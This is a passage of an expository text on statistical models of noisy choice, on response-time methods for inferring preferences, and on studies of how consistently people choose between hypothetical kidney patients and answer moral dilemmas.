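Repeating the kidney question a thousand times would not show which model is right, because each model has a number that can be adjusted to fit any share of answers for A above one half. To tell the models apart, researchers need to ask about other pairs.

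Suppose the volunteer also picks B over a third patient, C, eight times out of ten. In the logit model with constant error size, gaps add up, so the gap between A and C is 2 × ln 4. That makes the odds 16 to 1, so the volunteer should pick A over C 94% of the time. Probit gives 95%, so telling it from logit would take a great many answers. The tremble model gives 80% again. The random preference model allows anything from 60% to 100%, because B may or may not outrank A on the same days that C outranks B.

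A sharper test is to double every difference between A and B. If A would gain four more years of life and B has waited six years longer, the researcher changes these differences to eight and twelve years. When values are weighted sums, this doubles the gap in value between A and B, so reversals should become rare under logit and probit. They should stay at 20% under the tremble model and under the random preference model, where the effect of shifting weights also doubles.

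The tremble and random preference models predict different choices when one option is worse in every respect. Suppose patient D would gain fewer years than A and has also waited less. If the volunteer's weights on both features are always positive, no draw of weights can put D above A, so a single choice of D contradicts the random preference model. Under the tremble model, the volunteer would still pick D 20% of the time. Under logit and probit, the volunteer would also sometimes pick D, but less often the further D falls behind A.

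| Model | What 80% for A means | A over C, if B also beats C 80% of the time | A over B, all differences doubled | Choices of a patient worse in every respect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probit | Gap of 0.84σ | 95% | 95% | Rarer as the gap widens |
| Logit | Gap of 1.39s | 94% | 94% | Rarer as the gap widens |
| Tremble | Random answers on 40% of occasions | 80% | 80% | 20% |
| Random preference | A ranks higher on 80% of occasions | 60% to 100% | 80% | Never |

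Real people usually reverse their choices less often as the gap in value between the options widens. Psychologists first found this pattern in tasks with a correct answer, such as judging which of two lines is longer or which light is brighter. *Why Is Choice Stochastic?* (Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues, 2025) reviews similar evidence for choices between lotteries. Showing the pattern for preferences takes some care, because researchers have to estimate the gaps from the same kind of choices that the gaps are supposed to explain. A logit model fitted to coin tosses would also produce a curve on which reversals become rarer as the estimated gap grows. Some studies avoid this problem by estimating each person's values from some of their choices and looking for the pattern in the rest.

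This evidence counts against the tremble as a complete explanation, but people may both tremble and make errors that depend on the gap. If the volunteer still picks the wrong patient 3% of the time however large the gap, adding a tremble of 6% to a logit model would explain this. Choices of dominated options are also harder to interpret than they appear in the table, because people may notice at once that one patient is worse in every respect and then make fewer errors than expected from the gap alone.

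### Noise as a measure of strength

If reversals become rarer as the gap widens, the reversal rate can be used to measure the gap. The noise is then part of the signal. In 1958 the economist Gérard Debreu defined utility in this way: the gap between a and b is larger than the gap between c and d exactly when people choose a over b more often than they choose c over d. With logit, the conversion is:

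| Share choosing A | Gap in error units |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.41 |
| 80% | 1.39 |
| 95% | 2.94 |
| 99% | 4.60 |
| 100% | No finite value |

The last row shows that perfect consistency leaves the size of the gap unknown. Someone who picks A over B and B over C on every occasion reveals that A is best and C worst, but B could be just below A or just above C. The less consistent volunteer's answers tell us more about the size of the gap. A researcher could still measure the consistent person's strength of preference, in years of waiting, by adding to B's waiting time until the answer changes. But that requires a series of new questions, and it only works when something about the options can be adjusted.

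Ten answers give only a rough estimate of the gap. If a volunteer picks A eight times out of ten, the usual approximate 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about −0.2 to 2.9 error units, so it includes a slight preference for B. Another volunteer who picks A all ten times may not have a stronger preference, because someone whose true rate of picking A is 74% would do so about one time in twenty.

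Whether noise works as a measure also depends on what causes it. Under the random preference model, 80% is how often the volunteer's ranking favours A, and the volunteer may feel strongly every time. Experiments on why people's repeated choices differ provide evidence about which interpretation is right.

### Weak preferences and careless answers

The probit and logit formulas divide the gap by the size of the error, so choice data reveal only the ratio of the two. If one volunteer has a gap of 1.39 and an error size of 1, and another has a gap of 13.9 and an error size of 10, both pick A 80% of the time under the logit formula. Their choices can't distinguish the first volunteer, who has a mild preference and answers carefully, from the second, who cares ten times as much and answers carelessly.

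Statistical software hides the problem by fixing the error size at 1. This does not affect the ratio between weights. Suppose a volunteer's estimated weights are 0.6 for a year of life and 0.2 for a year of waiting. If the volunteer gets tired and the errors double in size, the estimates fall to 0.3 and 0.1, but three years of waiting still offset one year of life. Comparing the weights themselves across people or sessions can be misleading, because the tired volunteer would seem to care half as much about both features.

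Comparing one person's gaps between different pairs requires the errors to be equally large for every pair. That assumption can determine a study's conclusion. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) cites a finding by David Buschena and David Zilberman about expected utility theory, which says that people weigh the value of each outcome by its probability. Their data favoured rival theories when they assumed that errors were the same size in every choice, but no rival improved on expected utility when they let the size vary.

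The common ratio effect, a pattern economists have found in lottery choices, shows how this happens. In one version, people choose between 16 francs for certain and an 80% chance of 21 francs. They also choose between a 25% chance of 16 francs and a 20% chance of 21, which are the same prizes with both probabilities divided by four. Under expected utility theory, anyone who prefers the safer option in one pair must prefer it in the other. Many people instead choose the certain 16 francs in the first pair and the 20% chance of 21 francs in the second.

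Dividing both probabilities by four also divides the utility gap by four. Suppose a person takes the certain 16 francs 80% of the time, a logit gap of 1.39. In the scaled-down pair the gap is 0.35, so this person picks the safer lottery only 59% of the time. If asked about each pair once, the person would choose the safer option in the first pair and the riskier one in the second 33% of the time, and the reverse only 12% of the time. Errors of constant size produce all of this asymmetry, even though it looks like a systematic change in preference. McGranaghan and four co-authors argued in 2024 that noise of this kind could explain much of the evidence for the common ratio effect.

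### Choosing A more often without preferring it

If a volunteer picks A more often than B, we can infer that they prefer A only if we assume that errors in favour of A and errors in favour of B follow the same distribution. Probit and logit models make this assumption implicitly.

Suppose that on eight days A seems better to the volunteer by 1 unit, and on the other two days B seems better by 5. The average difference is (8 × 1 − 2 × 5)/10 = −0.2, which favours B. If the underlying preference is the average and the daily departures from it are noise, the volunteer prefers B but picks A, the wrong patient, on eight days out of ten.

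In *Time Will Tell* (2021), Alós-Ferrer and colleagues give an example in which such asymmetry arises naturally. A person chooses between 1 unit of money for certain and a 1 in 20 chance of 20 units. An amount of money x is worth x^α to the person, where α measures their attitude to risk. It varies from one occasion to the next and is equally likely to take any value from 0.4 to 1.4. The certain payment is then worth 1 and the lottery 20^α/20, so the person takes the certain payment whenever α is below 1, which is 60% of the time. But the certain payment is never worth more than the lottery by over 0.83, while the lottery can be worth 2.31 more than the certain payment. On average the lottery is worth about 0.05 more, yet an analyst who assumed symmetric errors would conclude that the person prefers the certain payment.

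The argument works however often the volunteer picks A, because someone can suppose that the rare errors towards B are large enough to make the average favour B. So without an assumption about how the errors are distributed, choice shares alone don't show which option the volunteer prefers. This is one case of a more general problem in separating values from errors.

One could instead define the volunteer's preference as the ranking they hold most often, rather than looking for the average. Eight out of ten would then favour A, and the size of the daily differences would be irrelevant. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues look for the average because, in their model, it equals the difference in underlying utility, though they accept that other summaries might be of interest.

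The average also depends on the scale used to compare different moods. The lottery example gives the certain payment a value of 1 whatever the person's attitude to risk. If winning 20 units is instead given a fixed value of 1, the person makes the same choices, but the average difference becomes about −0.05 and favours the certain payment. No number of further choices between these two options could show which scale is right.

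### What response times add

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues get around this problem by recording how long people take to answer. People usually decide faster when the options differ more. They take less time to say that 9 is larger than 2 than to say that 6 is larger than 5, and they choose faster between two colours when they like one much more than the other. So the faster a volunteer chooses B, the stronger their preference for it probably was at that moment.

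Let F_A(t) be the share of the answers for A that the volunteer gave within t seconds, and F_B(t) the same share for B. The volunteer's data reveal a preference for A if

P(A) × F_A(t) ≥ P(B) × F_B(t) for every time t

In a count of answers, this means that for any time limit, the volunteer has picked A within it at least as often as B. Suppose the eight answers for A took 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 5, 6 and 8 seconds, and the two for B took 4 and 7. Within four seconds the volunteer picked A four times and B once, and A is never behind, so the condition holds. If both answers for B had taken one second, the condition would fail, because B would be ahead two to nil after one second. Those two answers could then reflect strong preferences for B, as in the example with a difference of 5.

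The proof rests on a formula for averages. Write v for the difference in value that the volunteer perceives on a given occasion, positive when A seems better. Its average is

average of v = ∫₀^∞ [P(v > k) − P(v < −k)] dk

The bracket compares how often A seems better by more than k with how often B does. If larger differences always produce faster answers, the answers with a difference above k are exactly those given within some time t. The condition then guarantees that the bracket is never negative, so the average isn't either. This holds whatever the shape of the errors, and however much faster people answer as the difference grows.

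When the volunteer picks A and B equally often, the only evidence is in the response times, and the answers for B must be slower throughout. When the volunteer picks A eight times out of ten, the condition is easier to meet. F_B can then be up to four times as large as F_A, so the answers for B may even be somewhat faster.

If the errors are in fact symmetric, as in logit and probit, the true distributions always satisfy the condition, so an analyst who believes in logit loses nothing by using it, at least with enough data. However, the condition can never show that a volunteer prefers the option they pick less often. With unlimited time, every answer is counted, so the condition can hold only for an option that the volunteer picks at least half the time. In the lottery example, with the certain payment fixed at 1, the fastest answers would all be for the lottery, but most answers would be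 for the certain payment. The condition would then fail for both options, so the analyst would avoid the mistake but wouldn't learn that the person prefers the lottery.

### When speed means something else

The result replaces an assumption about errors with an assumption about speed, which is easier to check because researchers can observe response times but not errors in valuation. *Response time and utility* (2017) derives conditions that choices and response times must satisfy if the times depend only on the utility difference and always rise or always fall as it grows. Chabris and colleagues provide some direct support from a study in which people chose between money now and money later. Their estimates of how steeply people discount the future were nearly identical whether they used response times alone or the choices.

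But people also answer quickly when they don't pay attention. Recalde, Riedl and Vesterlund (2017) studied experiments in which people decide how much to contribute to a group, and found that fast deciders responded less to incentives and made more mistakes. If the kidney volunteer twice clicked on B without reading, the method would take the clicks as signs of a strong preference for B, and the condition might fail for no good reason. Careless clicks on A could be worse, because they could make the condition hold when it shouldn't. If A is always on the left, a volunteer who always clicks on the left-hand patient without reading will appear to clearly prefer A.

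Extra variation in response times does less harm if it is unrelated to the choice, for example when a noise in the corridor slows some answers at random. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues show that with symmetric errors the condition still holds then, provided the disturbance doesn't systematically make easy choices slower than hard ones.

### Testing the method on lotteries and snacks

Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues, in *Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences*, used the method to test whether the common ratio effect is only noise. They had 115 students in Zurich choose between pairs of lotteries, with each pair repeated 11 times but never twice in a row. The computer switched the lotteries between left and right to guard against habitual clicking on one side. One randomly selected choice determined each student's payment.

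The condition revealed a preference in 89.5% of cases on average. For each common ratio problem, the researchers looked only at people whose preferences it revealed in both pairs. In the first problem, 61% of them preferred the riskier lottery when both options were uncertain, but only 9% did when the alternative was certain. The other two problems gave similar results. If the assumption about speed is right, errors cannot explain this difference, however they are distributed, and the people who switched did prefer the safer option in one pair and the riskier option in the other, contrary to expected utility theory.

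The 89.5% is weaker evidence than it looks because a student who gave the same answer all 11 times meets the condition automatically, having no opposing answers to compare. In 42% of the records, all 11 answers were the same. If these records count among the revealed preferences, the condition failed in about 18% of the remaining cases.

Eleven repetitions also leave a lot to chance. If response times had nothing to do with preferences and followed the same distribution for both answers, A would still have a 78% chance of staying ahead throughout in a record of eight to two, because there are so many more answers for A. In a record of six to five, the chance would be 29%. The researchers smoothed the response times before checking the condition, so these probabilities don't apply exactly to their data, but they suggest that for lopsided records the method often just confirms the majority.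 One student who picked the riskier lottery six times out of eleven failed the condition, and the researchers drew no conclusion about that student's preference in that pair.

The condition failed more often in other data, for 39% of choices in the data used in *Time Will Tell* and for 43% and 23% in two further sets of lottery choices. The researchers interpret these failures as a sign that the assumption of symmetric errors may be unwarranted. Some of the failures must be due to small samples, since a person who is close to indifferent will often fail by chance even if their errors are perfectly symmetric.

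Prediction is a more demanding test. If errors are symmetric, response times can rank two patients whom the volunteer has never compared. Suppose the volunteer prefers both A and B to patient C. Transitivity does not determine whether the volunteer prefers A to B. But if the volunteer picks A over C quickly and B over C slowly, A is probably further above C than B is.

The right measure of speed is the time within which the volunteer has picked the preferred patient on half of all occasions. With ten repetitions, this is the time of the fifth-fastest answer in favour of that patient. If errors are symmetric, the perceived gap is larger than the true gap half the time. Those occasions produce the five fastest answers, so the fifth corresponds to the true gap, and its speed does not depend on how large the errors are. For a single person, we can therefore use response times to tell a weak preference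 from a noisy comparison, which we cannot do with choice shares. We can also use them to rank strengths of preference when the person almost never reverses a choice. We still cannot use them to compare strengths of preference between people, because one person may be slower than another.

*Time Will Tell* used this measure to predict choices between snacks with 81% accuracy. Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani (2023), in *Improving Risky-Choice Predictions Using Response Times*, tested it on two sets of lottery choices that other researchers had collected from 60 and 30 people. They ranked the lotteries by comparing each with a common reference lottery, then predicted the choices that did not involve the reference. They got 76% right in the larger set and 72% in the smaller one. Four standard models, which described each person's attitude to risk with a utility formula, got at most 60% and 59%.

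Some of this advantage may come from the response-time method being able to rank the lotteries in any order, rather than from the response times themselves. The standard models had to fit every choice with a single formula for the value of money. A fairer comparison would be with a method that ranks the lotteries by how often each person chose them over the reference, without using a formula or response times. If the errors are equally large for every pair, this method gives the correct ranking.

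Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani also predicted how often people would choose each lottery, which required the stronger assumption that errors follow the same distribution in every pair. The response-time method then missed the true share by an average of 21 percentage points in the larger set and 26 in the smaller one. At least one standard model did better in each set, with average misses of 14 and 19 points. But the standard model that did best on the larger set, which adds normally distributed errors to the utilities, did worst on the smaller one, missing by 40 points.

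## Simplified answers and changing answers in moral choices

A logit model with a weight for each feature assumes that the volunteer uses every feature in every answer. But two patients described by eight features each give the volunteer sixteen facts to consider, and people often use only some of them. They may let a single feature decide, or read from the top of the screen and stop when they have seen enough. They have simplified the question if, on reflection, they would count the ignored features as relevant. A volunteer who simplifies can contradict themselves without ever making a random error, or give the same answer every time while leaving out most of what they care about.

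### When the order on the screen decides

Suppose a volunteer has to choose between two patients who differ in four features. On reflection, the volunteer would count all four, and the table shows how many points they would give each difference.

| Feature | Patient A | Patient B | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained | 20 | 10 | 5 for A |
| Chance of rejecting the kidney | 2% | 10% | 4 for A |
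| Years waiting | 3 | 9 | 3 for B |
| Dependants | 0 | 2 | 2 for B |

Counting all the features, A wins 9 points to 5. But the volunteer looks only at the top two on the screen, and the researcher shuffles the order each time so that no feature always benefits from its position. A wins 5 to 3 if years of life and waiting time are at the top, but B wins 5 to 0 if waiting time and dependants are. That is the only one of the six possible pairs for which B wins, so over many repetitions the volunteer picks A five times out of six.

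An analyst who fits a logit model with all four features sees odds of 5 to 1 and concludes that the volunteer prefers A by ln 5, or about 1.6 error units, and occasionally makes an error. In fact the volunteer makes no random errors, and anyone who knew the rule and the order on the screen could predict every answer. The answers for B are still noise in the sense that nothing about the patients has changed.

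The result would be worse without the shuffling. With waiting time always listed first and dependants second, the volunteer would pick B every time. Their response stability would be 100%, but every answer would be the opposite of the one they would give after considering every feature. Researchers can detect such a rule by recording the order with each answer and checking whether features affect the choice more when they are listed near the top.

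### Ignored features in choice experiments

Economists who run choice experiments call ignoring a feature of the options "attribute non-attendance", and they have several ways of looking for it. Jiang, Street and colleagues (2025), in *How do Design Characteristics Affect Respondent Engagement?*, inferred it from people's choices. They asked 1,432 Australians to make 21 choices each between two states of ill health, which differed in mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain and anxiety. Their model sorts people into classes by which features they ignore. Each class gives zero weight to the features it ignores and has the same weights as the other classes for the rest.

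When the two states differed in all five features, the model assigned only 22% to 28% of people to the class that used all five, depending on how the researchers had constructed the questions. When two features were the same in both states, leaving three to weigh, the share was 28% to 54%. But the estimated share of people who ignored all five features also rose with these easier questions under three of the four construction methods, in one case from 8.5% to 22.9%.

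The model does not reliably distinguish people who ignore self-care from people who care little about it. It gives everyone who considers self-care the same weight on it, so a person whose true weight is a tenth of that fits best in a class with a weight of zero. Yet this person has not simplified anything, and their answers accurately reflect what they value. Jiang and colleagues accept that their figures may be upper limits. *Discrete choice analysis of health worker job preferences in Ethiopia* supports this, because its estimated rates of ignoring features fell substantially, though not to zero, when its model let weights differ between people. The same caution applies to *Attribute nonattendance in COVID‐19 vaccine choice*, a study of the Chinese public. Its model also assumed common weights. It put only 9.5% of respondents in the class that considered all four features of a vaccine,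 and implied that 73% ignored the price. Some of those people may have noticed the price and decided that it was unimportant compared with the protection.

*Lost in the crowd?* used eye tracking to test whether 32 people looked at every feature when choosing between conventional and complementary medicine. All 32 did in the simplest question, and about half did in the two most complex ones. On average, they missed only 0.45 features per question. A single glance counted as looking, so people may not have used every feature they looked at. If people behave similarly in other choice experiments, they have seen most of the features they leave out of their decisions.

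Researchers can also ask people how they chose. When Jiang and colleagues asked, 83% of the people whom the model classed as using every feature agreed that they had considered the whole description, as did 56% of those it classed as using none. The second group took a median of 3.2 minutes over the 21 choices, against 6.3 minutes for the first, so the classes seem to separate careful from careless respondents. But for more than half of the second group, either the model's classification or the person's answer must be wrong. Self-reports also depend on the setting. According to *Mode and Frame Matter*, members of an internet panel were more likely to say they had considered every feature than people interviewed in person, even though the interviewers were trained to keep respondents engaged. The panel members may have been more attentive, or they may have given the answer they thought the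 survey company wanted.

There is some evidence that people rely on the features they see first. The Australian questions listed mobility first and anxiety last. Compared with the answers of people who used every feature, the whole sample's answers made mobility seem more important and anxiety less important. We would expect this if people who simplify tend to stop before the end of the list. However, Jiang and colleagues did not vary the order to test this, and the earlier studies they cite conflict on whether order matters.

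### How people explain their choices

In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 Americans about how they would allocate kidneys if they were on a hospital committee. The participants discussed which features of a patient should count, then chose between two patients in each of three pairs and explained their choices. In the first pair, the patients differed only in two features that the participant had called relevant, with one feature favouring each patient. The other two pairs were ones on which volunteers in a study by Boerstler and colleagues had often changed their answers. The interviewees split 14 to 6 on one of these pairs and 12 to 8 on the other.

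Eight participants used a single feature to settle a difficult choice. One decided by years of life "in a spot of indecisiveness". Another, looking at the same pair, said that the positives and negatives cancelled out, and chose the patient who had waited longer. Four others gave each patient points and compared the totals, which is close to the weighted sum that most statistical models assume.

Seven participants disregarded differences they considered small. One of them ignored a two-year difference in waiting time because the patients also differed by five years of life. This looks like simplification, since the participant did think waiting time mattered. But the same participant also refused to distinguish between one dependant and two, because they thought the suffering of even one child who loses a parent was already enormous. That is a considered view about how much dependants matter,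 and a model that gives every extra dependant the same weight would misrepresent it. Half of the participants used some such threshold or transformation.

Rules with thresholds can produce cycles even when people apply them perfectly. One participant looked at years of life first, and at dependants only if the years were close. Suppose that "close" means a difference of less than five years, and that there are three patients:

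| Patient | Years of life gained | Dependants |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 0 |
| B | 16 | 1 |
| C | 12 | 2 |

A and B are close in age, so the participant would choose B over A based on dependants. B and C are also close in age, so the participant would choose C over B for the same reason. But A and C are eight years apart, so the participant would choose A over C based on age. Together, these choices break transitivity. The participant would give the same answers even if we repeated the three questions for a year, so a test of response stability would not reveal any problem.

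Four of the 20 interviewees changed their minds as they talked about whether a feature was relevant. One had dismissed working hours, then began to treat them as a sign of the patient's quality of life, "even though I said that shouldn't matter". The interview may have helped these people discover what they thought, or it may have led them to consider things they would otherwise have left out. Several participants also wanted facts that the descriptions did not include, which is another source of inconsistency. A volunteer who imagines a small child when reading "one dependant" on Monday and a teenager on Thursday may answer differently without any change in values.

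Twenty people are too few to show how common each rule is. Their explanations may also be tidier than their thinking. Many said that giving each feature a weight came closest to how they decided, but they could only say which features mattered more, not by how much. Some confused their own method with the policy they would recommend to a hospital.

### Ten sessions in two weeks

Boerstler and colleagues measured how often people change their answers in two studies, with 30 participants in the first and 82 in the second. Each person had up to ten sessions over two weeks and chose between patients in 60 pairs per session. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, once per session in the first study and twice in the second. The researchers switched the patients between left and right and shuffled the features to make the repeated pairs harder to recognise.

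In the second study, the researchers chose three of the six pairs so that nearly everyone would agree on them. Average response stability on these pairs was between 99.0% and 99.6%. The other three pairs were controversial, and their average stability was 85.8%, 86.4% and 87.9%. Individual scores on the controversial pairs ranged from 50% to 100%, and only five people gave the same answer every time on all six pairs. People were more consistent in the first study, where the patients had four features rather than five. Their stability was 90% to 95% on the pairs the researchers had expected to be controversial, but only one of these pairs divided the participants much.

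The near-perfect score on easy pairs shows that inattention was rare. Lapses like those in the tremble model would be equally common on easy and controversial pairs, so they can explain only about one percentage point of the 12% to 14% of answers on controversial pairs that went against a person's usual choice. The researchers discarded sessions in which someone failed an attention check, so inattention may be more common in ordinary surveys.

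Slips of the finger were also rare. In the second study, a window opened after every choice, showing participants which patient they were about to give the kidney to and letting them confirm or go back. They went back in less than 2% of trials, even on the controversial pairs. Participants may have got used to clicking the window away without reading it, since a person who finished the study saw it 600 times. But if most of the reversals had been slips that people could notice at once, they would have gone back more often.

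Hurry does not seem to be why people changed their answers either. On the controversial pairs, people took a median of 8 seconds over answers that went against their usual choice, compared with 6 or 7 seconds over all answers to the pair. When Boerstler and colleagues kept only answers that took at least nine seconds, the average stability across the repeated pairs was 92.1%, compared with 93.1% for all answers.

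Conflict between the features seems to make a pair difficult, rather than the number of features that differ. In one of the uncontroversial pairs, the patients differed in all five features, as they did in the three controversial ones, yet people gave their usual answer 99.0% of the time. To measure the conflict, Boerstler and colleagues estimated each participant's weights and used them to calculate the gap between the values that person placed on the two patients. On the controversial pairs, this gap correlated with response stability at 0.43. The correlation is partly circular, because the weights were estimated from all of a person's answers, including those to the repeated pairs.

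### A larger study of the same question

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with more people and more complicated descriptions of patients. Participants took part in up to five sessions, about two days apart, and again saw 60 pairs per session, with six pairs repeated twice in each. Each patient had eight features, including past violent crimes and the chance that the body would reject the kidney. The researchers analysed the 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three sessions.

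| | Boerstler and colleagues, first study | Boerstler and colleagues, second study | Keswani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the analysis | 19 | 52 | 404 |
| Sessions | Up to 10 | Up to 10 | 3 to 5 |
| Features per patient | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| Average stability, by pair | 90% to 99% | 86% to 99% | 80% to 94% |

People departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair of patients. They were most consistent on the two pairs in which seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other. They were less consistent when four features favoured each patient, or when two favoured each and the other four were equal. So reducing the differences from eight to four did not make the choice easier if those four still conflicted.

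Keswani and colleagues then looked at which features of the pair and the person were associated with reversals. They measured a pair's difficulty by how similarly the person valued the two patients, this time estimating those values from answers to other pairs, which avoids the circularity. People's answers were less stable when the pair was difficult, when they answered slowly, and when they spread their weight over many features.

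The entropy of the weights measures how widely they are spread across the eight features. With natural logarithms, it is 0 if one feature has all the weight and ln 8, or 2.08, if all eight have equal weight. In the regression, each additional unit of entropy was associated with a drop of 11.7 percentage points in response stability. Someone who weighs four features equally has an entropy 0.69 higher than someone who weighs two equally, so their expected stability is about 8 percentage points lower.

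### Looking for changes in the decision rule

Participants answered many more pairs than the six that were repeated, and those other answers can also show whether someone is deciding in the same way as before. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate model to each participant's answers in each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. In the second study, the models for two sessions of the same person agreed on 79.6% of pairs on average. Sixty answers are not enough to identify a rule exactly, so some of the disagreement comes from the method. To find out how much, the researchers used a computer to generate answers that followed a fixed list of rules without error. Models fitted to these answers agreed on 88.6% of pairs.

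They interpret the remaining nine points as evidence that people change how they decide from one session to the next. But the computer made no errors, and a person with fixed weights who sometimes errs would also fall short of 88.6%. A better baseline would be simulated volunteers with fixed weights who err as often as the real ones.

Models of two different people agreed on 73.4% of pairs, so participants seemed to agree with themselves only about six points more than with strangers. However, the models of different people were each fitted to up to 600 answers, while the models of single sessions, used to measure self-agreement, were each fitted to 60. More data makes estimates more precise, which tends to raise agreement. If the models of strangers had also been limited to 60 answers, the gap would probably have been larger.

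Keswani and colleagues made a similar comparison between sessions, correcting for chance agreement. The models agreed less when the sessions were further apart. This is better evidence of real change, because constant random error lowers agreement equally whether two sessions are two days or eight days apart. The change was small, though. The rank correlation with elapsed time was −0.12, so time accounts for only about 1.4% of the variation in the ranks.

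They also divided participants into four groups, by whether they were above or below the median in the stability of their answers and in the stability of their models. The two measures usually went together. Of the participants, 147 were stable in both and 153 were unstable in both, but only 49 had stable answers and changing models, and 55 had the opposite combination.

In the two groups with stable answers, the decision rules grew simpler from session to session, as people gave more weight to the feature that mattered most to them. Keswani and colleagues offer two explanations. The participants may have become tired and relied on one feature to save effort, in which case their early answers represent them better. Or they may have worked out what they cared about, in which case their late answers do. The choices look the same in either case, and the data did not include the participants'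 reasons, which might have shown which explanation was right. A third possibility is that the participants got better at the task. If they made fewer random errors in later sessions, the weights on features they never cared about would shrink towards zero, and the fitted rule would look simpler even though their actual rule had not changed.

In the group that was unstable in both respects, the weights shifted a lot from session to session. The total shift rose steeply over time, with a reported correlation of 0.74. That correlation means less than it seems to, because the total adds up the shifts from each session to the next and so cannot go down. The size of the shifts is more informative, but some of it must come from fitting weights to sixty erratic answers.

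### What inconsistency does to predictions

To make an AI system decide as a particular person would, developers have to predict that person's answers. Keswani and colleagues trained a small neural network on each participant's answers and tested it on answers left out of training. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable in both respects than for people who were stable in both. They also trained GPT-2, an early language model, on half of all participants' answers pooled together. The difference was then only 5 points, but the model made more errors in every group, presumably because it had learned a compromise between people who disagree.

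An error rate that grows with time is better evidence that preferences changed than a higher error rate alone, which could come from random errors that no model can predict. In the group that was unstable in both respects, predictions got worse as the test questions got further from the training session, and this was clear for three of the four sessions on which the researchers trained their networks. According to the regression for networks trained on the first session, the error rate in this group rose from about 27% on the tenth question after that session to about 31% on the 240th. For the most stable group, it rose from about 15% to 17%. Gradual change therefore added a few percentage points to the error rate, but most of the errors were there from the start.

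### Consistent answers can be incomplete

People who used fewer features gave more consistent answers, which can happen because ignoring features can widen the gap between the options. Suppose that for a volunteer who counts every feature, those in favour of patient A add up to 10 points and those in favour of B to 9. If the error size is 1, the logit formula predicts that this volunteer will pick A 73% of the time. Another volunteer has the same values and error size but looks only at years of life, which are worth 4 points and favour A. That volunteer will pick A 98% of the time. The second volunteer's answers are more consistent, but they ignore 15 of the 19 points the volunteer would have counted on reflection.

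Researchers who judge the quality of answers by their stability would therefore prefer the second volunteer. If they exclude inconsistent participants, as survey companies sometimes do, they may exclude the people who tried hardest to take everything into account. A longer questionnaire may also produce more consistent answers, if tired respondents start to consider only one feature.

A person who cares about only one thing can answer consistently without simplifying. Comparing the features the consistent participants used with those they considered important can help show whether they had simplified. Keswani and colleagues asked participants who had finished all five sessions to score the influence of each feature. The scores differed most from the fitted weights in the two groups with stable answers, apparently because these people named more features as important than they had used. This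 is only weak evidence of simplification, because the difference between the groups was barely significant. There was no difference when the researchers used participants' rankings of the features or their written descriptions of how they had decided.

The finding that consistent people use fewer features may be partly an artefact. If a participant tossed a coin for every pair, the fitted model would give each of the eight features some weight by chance, and none would stand out. With features on a common scale, the expected entropy of the weights is about 1.8, close to the maximum of 2.08, so the participant would seem to weigh nearly all the features. Any random error in real participants' answers pushes the estimate in the same direction. Some inconsistent people may therefore seem to consider more features than they do.

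### More than random error?

Because instability is associated with difficulty, entropy and response time, Keswani and colleagues conclude that it is "not just 'random noise'" but reflects how participants think. Whether this follows depends on what random noise would look like. If the only noise were a tremble, difficult pairs would be as stable as easy ones, and the data clearly contradict that.

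In logit and probit models, however, reversals are more common on difficult pairs even though the volunteer's values never change and the errors are entirely random. Keswani and colleagues measured difficulty as the negative of the estimated logit gap, so a theory of random error predicts a link between their measure and reversals.

The other associations have similar explanations. Near ties also slow people down, so slow answers and reversals should occur together even if the errors are random. Entropy could be associated with reversals because someone who weighs many features encounters more near ties, or because errors inflate the entropy estimate. The regression adjusts for difficulty, but it estimates difficulty from a limited number of answers, so part of the effect of near ties could still be attributed to entropy.

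Near-indifference also means that some reversals may not be errors. Boerstler and colleagues suggest that some participants may have been indifferent between two patients with similar scores, so they could have picked A one day and B the next while following the same strategy. They add that the patients themselves would care about the result.

Researchers who ask about each pair twice per session can run a sharper test by comparing answers within a session to answers on different days. Suppose one volunteer always prefers A but chooses B by mistake 20% of the time. Two of this volunteer's answers will differ 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2), whether they are given ten minutes or a week apart. Another volunteer makes no errors but prefers B on one day in five. This volunteer's answers also differ 32% of the time on different days, but never on the same day. If real participants contradicted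 themselves much less within a session than between sessions, random error could not be the whole explanation. The test requires participants to have forgotten their earlier answer, since a person who recognises a pair may repeat the answer just to be consistent.

### How far the results apply

The figures of 6% and 20% are averages for six pairs that the researchers picked to range from easy to difficult, so they don't apply to moral choices in general. Easier pairs would have produced lower figures. The patients were imaginary, and the participants were members of the public who faced no consequences for a careless answer. A doctor who has to justify a decision to a family might be more consistent, or might worry about more features and be less consistent.

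Many participants also dropped out. The larger study's analysis includes only a third of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks, and 132 finished all five sessions. In the second study, Boerstler and colleagues analysed 52 of their 82 recruits. If the people who left were less interested in the task, the published figures probably understate how often ordinary survey respondents would change their answers.

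Answers to a different kind of moral question are similarly unstable. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) gave 288 participants six dilemmas in which somebody could save five people by sacrificing one. Participants rated on a seven-point scale whether the person should do it, then rated the same dilemmas again six to eight days later, with the characters' names changed. They gave a different rating 49% of the time. In 14% of cases they moved from one side of the scale to the other, by 3.6 points on average. That share ranged from 8% to 20% depending on the dilemma.

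The 14% isn't directly comparable with the kidney results, because it is the chance that two answers conflict, while the kidney studies measured how often people depart from their usual answer. A person with a response stability of 86% gives conflicting answers in about 24% of pairs of repetitions. Allowing for variation between participants, the average rate of conflicting answers for a controversial kidney pair would be about a fifth. The dilemmas therefore seem to have produced somewhat fewer outright reversals, although another 11% of ratings moved to or from the neutral midpoint, an option the kidney volunteers did not have.

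Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that moral philosophers need not worry about people who change their minds for a reason, for instance after discussing a case with a friend. They invited their participants back a third time to find out whether they had changed their minds for reasons like this. Rehren's *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* compared judgments about such dilemmas with judgments about the statements in two moral questionnaires. All three kinds of judgment were about equally stable, and reasons could not easily explain the changes.

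## Mistakes: answers that people take back

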